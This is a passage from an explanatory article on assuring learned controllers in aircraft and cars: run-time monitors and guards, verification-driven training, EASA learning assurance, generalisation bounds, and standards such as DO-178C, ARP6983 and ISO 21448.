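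The network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line from camera images. Three monitors estimate the same distance without the network, one from GPS, one from conventional image processing and one from inertial sensors. A selector uses whichever estimate has the highest confidence. Another program commands normal speed, slow or halt, depending on where the aircraft is and where it would come to rest if halted. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the estimates time to improve, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway. A fourth monitor checks whether the images resemble the training data, so that the aircraft can resume normal speed after an intervention. The engineers generated the selector and the stopping logic from formal specifications, with proofs of correctness.

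To provoke failures, Cofer's taxiing demonstration used a network trained only on morning pictures and ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Cofer gives no counts of missed or false alarms, so the demonstration shows that the design can handle a staged failure, but not how often it would miss a real one. Cofer also asks whether monitors and a backup can be easier to verify than the network they guard. Taxiing is a favourable case because an aircraft on the ground can simply stop.

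Researchers have since flown learned controllers with such guards. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024), neural networks trained by reinforcement learning controlled drones that imitated spacecraft motion during an inspection task, while a run-time system enforced limits on the drones' position and speed.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a guard on a modified F-16 fighter. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its fallback is a level turn of up to 180 degrees. The guard predicts what would happen if the aircraft began that turn now, and calculates the smallest margin *h* by which it would stay within its limits. It then mixes the two commands:

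command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × fallback's command, where *λ* = *e*^(−*βh*).

The constant *β* determines how early the guard begins to act. The fallback contributes 5 per cent of the command when *βh* is 3, 61 per cent when *βh* is 0.5, and all of it when the margin reaches zero. Singletary and colleagues prove that this blending keeps the modelled aircraft within its limits.

In September 2024, the pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force in 14 tests over five flights. All 14 tests were reported as successful. In one, the pilot tried to climb above 22,700 feet and then descend below 18,700 feet, and the guard prevented both.

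In the g-force test, the guard kept its commands between 0.2 and 4 g, but the measured force went past the limits by fractions of a g. In the model, the force approaches the commanded value gradually and never overshoots it. The model also treats the aircraft as a single point, ignores wind and sets the angle of attack to zero. The overshoot was harmless here, but an engineer who needed a strict limit of 4 g would have to set the guard's limit lower.

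If the 14 tests had been a random sample of the situations the aircraft will meet, 14 successes would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the guard fails in at most 19 per cent of them. The tests were deliberate attempts to break the limits, which makes the result more impressive but gives no failure rate for ordinary use. The proof places few requirements on the pilot's commands, so a learned controller could replace the human pilot, but these flights did not test one.

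### Combining proofs, monitors and training

Mitsch, in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, proposes using one formal model to train, verify and monitor a learned controller:

1. A theorem prover establishes which commands are safe in each state of the model, for an unlimited time.
2. ModelPlex turns this result into a formula that tests a single command.
3. During training, the learner's reward depends partly on how far each command is from failing the test. The learner can therefore receive a warning without having to crash first.
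4. A neural network verifier tries to prove that the trained network's commands pass the test in every state. Where it finds exceptions, the engineer retrains the network or relies on a monitor to block the unsafe commands.

This plan avoids computing reachable sets step by step. Mitsch says that method gives useful guarantees for seconds at most, while a flight may last for hours. The theorem prover handles the passage of time, and the verifier only has to analyse the network on its own. The reward is less certain to help, given Fulton and colleagues' experience with penalties. A graded margin gives the learner more information than a penalty for a rejected action, but Mitsch notes that its scaling can strongly affect learning.

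Mitsch also suggests comparing safety margins during use with those seen in training, since a change could indicate unfamiliar conditions before anything goes wrong. This comparison would not help on the wet road if the margin is calculated with the dry-road braking figure, because the margin would look normal until the car brakes.

Fulton and colleagues suggest that after a monitor finds a mismatch, the system should work out why its prediction was wrong, correct its model and generate new control rules with a proof. In exploratory experiments, a learner that discovered the effects of its own actions produced much better safety rules than the ones the researchers had supplied in advance. A car that measured braking of 4 on a wet road could similarly start braking at 50 metres next time. But the braking figure would come from one stretch of road, and the proof of the new rule would again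 depend on that figure being right for the next stretch.

AI could also write the monitors. Zheng and colleagues suggest having language models draft monitoring rules and safety limits, which an independent tool then checks against the properties they are meant to enforce. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (Gopinath, 2026) proposes running the proof checker Lean inside the components' operating system, so that components can take a joint step only after checking that it meets their shared rules. Gopinath acknowledges that engineers would still have to prove that the model matches the implementation and its effects on the outside world.

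## What regulators accept as evidence

An aviation authority has to approve an aircraft with a learned component before an airline can use it. Proofs, test results and run-time monitors depend on assumptions about the world, so the authority must decide which evidence is good enough. For ordinary software, authorities mostly examine how the developer worked, and they are now adapting that approach to neural networks.

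### Why the software standard does not fit

DO-178C is the software standard that both the American and European aviation authorities accept. The developer breaks the aircraft's requirements down into requirements for each program and each of its parts, and records which requirement every piece of code serves. The developer then writes tests from the requirements and measures how much of the code the tests run. If no test runs a line, a test or a requirement is missing, or the line should not be there.

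Suppose a hand-written braking program contains the rule "if the estimated distance is below 20 metres, brake fully". A reviewer can find the requirement behind that line and check that the developer tested it at 19.9 and 20.1 metres.

A neural network's behaviour is in its parameters, so the same code can run a network that brakes and one that accelerates. Each of the small ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks has 13,305 parameters, and nobody can say which requirement a given parameter serves. Measuring test coverage does not help either. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, points out that every input exercises every unit to some degree, so a single test can reach 100 per cent coverage. According to the same paper, an industry committee's earlier review of the existing standards, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence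 in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), concluded that the traditional methods are not sufficient on their own.

DO-178C sorts software into levels by the harm a failure could do, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). Level A software has to meet 71 objectives and level D software 26. The standard sets no maximum failure rate for any level, because no one could run enough tests to confirm the one-in-a-billion rate that aviation requires of its most critical systems. Even for ordinary software, approval therefore depends on the developer's process, though reviewers can also read the code.

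### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its substitute learning assurance and describes it in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. The developer must show, "at an adequate level of confidence", that they have found and corrected the errors in the learning process. The trained component must also perform as required, cope with disturbances and generalise, which means performing adequately on new inputs. The agency's 2021 draft was more ambitious and referred to "providing guarantees" of generalisation, according to Aviation Today's *EASA Awaits Industry Feedback* (2021).

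The developer first defines the conditions of use by listing parameters, such as altitude and weather, with a permitted range for each. The list for the whole system is its operational domain. A more detailed list for the learned component is its operational design domain, which for a camera might add brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. The component's ranges can be narrower than the system's, for example if the network works only in better weather.

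She must then check that her data cover the conditions on this list and represent them fairly. She must also record where the data came from and how accurate the labels are, and use separate data for training, tuning and the final test. She may fill gaps with synthetic data from models or virtual sensors, but those data are only as realistic as the model that produced them.

Every later step depends on the list of conditions. If the engineer with the tank lists only the water level, comparing her data with the list cannot reveal that the second supply pipe was shut throughout. EASA expects subject experts to review whether the parameters and their ranges are correct and complete. This check is sensible because experts can contribute knowledge that is not in the data, but they can also overlook things, as the designers of the early-warning radar at Thule overlooked the moon.

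#### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw the development of a system as a V, with requirements going down one side and verification coming up the other. EASA and Daedalean, a company that develops learned systems for aircraft, extended the V to a W to make room for training:

1. Write requirements for the learned component, then collect and prepare the data.
2. Train the model.
3. Check the trained model against its requirements.
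4. Convert it into the form that will run on the aircraft's computer.
5. Check the converted model on that computer.
6. Verify the data and the learning process independently, and confirm that the component meets its requirements.

The fourth and fifth steps address the implementation gap. Repeating the tests on the aircraft's own computer would expose a network like the one Szász and colleagues designed to fail when run at a different numerical precision. If the developer later changes the computer, she has to work out which checks to repeat.

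#### Explanations and monitoring

EASA also requires explanations of how the component reaches its results. Pilots need brief ones they can use in flight, while engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need technical detail. An explanation can reveal, for example, that a runway detector is responding to the grass beside the runway, but it cannot show that the detector is right about pictures nobody has examined. The agency accepts that developers may not always be able to open the "AI black box", in which case they have to reduce the remaining risk in other ways.

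Once in service, the system has to detect when it leaves its operational design domain or receives unfamiliar inputs, and record data for later analysis. The recordings can show that conditions have drifted from the training data. They can also reveal a condition missing from the original list, though perhaps only after an incident.

### Bounds on generalisation

One of the objectives, LM-04, calls for quantifiable generalisation bounds. Such a bound, a form of PAC guarantee, is an upper limit, at a stated confidence, on how much worse a network performs on new inputs than on the data used to develop it. The resulting requirements go back to the engineers who assess the safety of the whole system, who must then account for the network's possible errors. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that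 the agency sets objectives like this one without specifying how to meet them.

A simple bound shows why LM-04 is difficult. If training could have produced any of *M* different networks, then with confidence 1 − *β* the error rate on new inputs exceeds the error rate on *N* random training examples by at most

√((ln *M* + ln(1/*β*)) / 2*N*).

If a network has *p* parameters, each stored in 32 bits, *M* is at most 2³²ᵖ. In the table, *β* is one in a million.

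| Case | Limit on the increase with a million examples | Examples needed for a limit of 1 percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| Training a network with 13,305 parameters | 38 percentage points | 1.5 billion |
| Training a network with 10 million parameters | none (the formula gives over 1,000) | 1.1 trillion |
| Testing a finished network on fresh examples | 0.26 percentage points | 69,000 |

Researchers have derived much better bounds than this one, but large networks remain a problem for them too. EASA commissioned a two-year project, MLEAP, to find practical ways of meeting its objectives. In *MLEAP*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues reported in 2024 that selected bounds could be precise for networks of moderate size, but that the results for deep networks were "inconclusive". They also warned that some bounds improve as a network's actual generalisation gets worse.

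The last row of the table suggests that a developer can obtain a limit more easily by testing the finished network on fresh data. That limit does not depend on the network's size. However, both methods assume that the examples come from the same distribution as the inputs in use. Galibert and colleagues likewise say that guarantees are hard to provide because the bounds rest on assumptions about data quality. They recommend adding statistical tests, simulation, conformal prediction and error analysis.

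Their own examples show why the errors need a closer look. One is a network that finds damage in pictures of aircraft, with a target accuracy of 95 per cent. If the 5 per cent it gets wrong are shallow dents, the network may still be useful, but not if they include most of the lightning strikes. An average error rate does not distinguish between these cases.

The project had even less success in measuring whether data are complete and representative. Drawing on more than 80 references, Galibert and colleagues identified more than fifteen factors that affect these properties. No method they tested could isolate even a few of them, and all the methods gave imprecise answers that experts had to interpret. Galibert and colleagues also found that formal verification of robustness is mostly limited to small regions around particular inputs. Proofs about a network can therefore be part of the evidence,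 but they rarely cover its whole operating domain.

EASA responds to these gaps by limiting where developers can use learned components. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA says it will initially not accept components trained by supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, at level A or B. It allows unsupervised learning, which uses no labels, only at level D, citing, for example, the immaturity of methods for LM-04. A developer can't obtain a lower level for the network by arguing that it is only a small part of the system.

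### How far the rules have got

The concept paper is guidance, and EASA is still preparing binding rules. In November 2025 it published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in response to the European Union's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. The comment period closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency had not yet published its responses to the comments. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

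In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning and systems that reason from explicit rules and knowledge. It also covers advanced automation, in which the person responsible may be remote or absent. Such systems need stronger evidence because no pilot is there to correct a mistake.

European and American engineers are also writing a joint standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It would give developers one process that both authorities could accept, as DO-178C does for ordinary software. The first version covers only supervised learning that stops before the system enters service, and only up to level C. In SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee reported about 1,800 comments on the first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026.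 It missed that date, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. An analysis of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027.

#### The American approach

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) starts from individual projects, and its 2024 roadmap contains no detailed certification rules. Developers use the existing process where they can and agree with the FAA on additional evidence where they can't. The first approvals will cover networks that do not change after they enter service.

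Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early case from Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works. A small network recommends cruising altitudes to the pilot, who makes the decision. The software is rated level D because a bad recommendation would do little harm. Collins submitted the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results, and the FAA approved this evidence as a way of showing compliance.

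The network does the same job as a conventional algorithm with much less computing, so the developer can run both on any input and compare the answers, just as a checker can compare a neural abstraction with known equations. A computer can likewise check a collision-avoidance network that compresses a table of advice against every entry in that table. A network that recognises runways has no such reference, so approving one would be a much better test of the process.

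The FAA is concerned that the joint standard emphasizes development too much and the finished product too little. It wants developers to set requirements for measurable properties of the trained model, including its expected error, the statistical confidence in its outputs and their sensitivity to small changes in the input, and then to show that the deployed system meets them. The data must also cover the domain of valid inputs. Finite data can seem to cover that domain and still miss a fault, as the recordings of the faulty tank did.

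### Safety cases for road vehicles

Standards for automated cars often require a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Each claim in the argument needs evidence or further claims to support it. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, and AMLAS, a method for learned components from the University of York, take this approach. Bezzecchi and colleagues say the joint aviation standard has drawn on both.

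In a safety case for the braking car, the main claim might be that the car avoids pedestrians in a given city at up to 50 km/h. One supporting claim would be that the test pictures represent that city's streets. The developer has to write this assumption down, so a reviewer can challenge it. But the developer chooses which claims to include, and a hazard nobody thought of will be missing from the argument.

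ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a perception network misclassifying a pedestrian as a shadow. It divides situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer redesigns the system to reduce the risk from known hazards, and searches for unknown ones through analysis and testing, until the remaining risk is acceptable. It is hard to know when to stop searching, because nobody can count the hazards that have been missed.

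ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, gives guidance on AI components in road vehicles, including their data, their safety argument and monitoring after release. It is a publicly available specification, a provisional document that ISO reviews after three years. It is not a law, but regulators can refer to it.

The United Nations has a regulation for automated lane keeping, and its forum for vehicle regulations scheduled a broader one on automated driving systems for adoption in June 2026. The draft combines a safety case with an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests on tracks and public roads, and reporting after release. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and the federal rule on emergency braking specifies track tests instead of a safety case.

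### Diligence and behaviour

Process evidence is a reasonable basis for approval when nobody can prove that a system is safe or test it for long enough. A careful process finds many errors, including mislabelled pictures, test data that leaked into training, a season missing from the recordings, and a model damaged during conversion.

Critics can reply that such an approval certifies the developer's diligence more than the system's behaviour. This is largely true of learned components, and less true of ordinary software. Suppose a hand-written program opened a valve whenever the level was between 0.553 and 0.557. Under DO-178C, a reviewer could find a line with no requirement behind it, and coverage measurement could show that no test had run it. In a network, the same fault could arise from thousands of parameters that no reviewer can interpret. If no test fell in that range, a diligent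 developer would submit the same evidence as for a network without the fault. A verifier could find the fault in a small network, which is a good reason to require proofs wherever the tools can handle them. But a proof about the network would not reveal a fault in the plant, such as the one in the faulty tank.

Regulators also know much less about how well learning assurance works. The first version of DO-178 dates from the early 1980s, so they have decades of experience with software developed under it. EASA acknowledges that it has little operating experience with learning assurance. Until regulators have more, the limits on how critical a learned component can be are at least as important as the process itself.

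The third issue of the concept paper would relax the required assurance levels in some cases. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a summary of the concept paper's opening chapters, a system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall could qualify for a level one step lower, except for the most catastrophic failures. This is sensible because a system can prevent more accidents than it causes without being provably safe, but a developer would need evidence of that benefit before approval.

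The proposal would let developers gather data through "shadow operations", in which the system runs on a real aircraft without controlling it. This would show how a perception network performs on real images, but it would provide much weaker evidence about a learned controller, because the human pilot's commands, not the controller's, would determine every situation it encountered.
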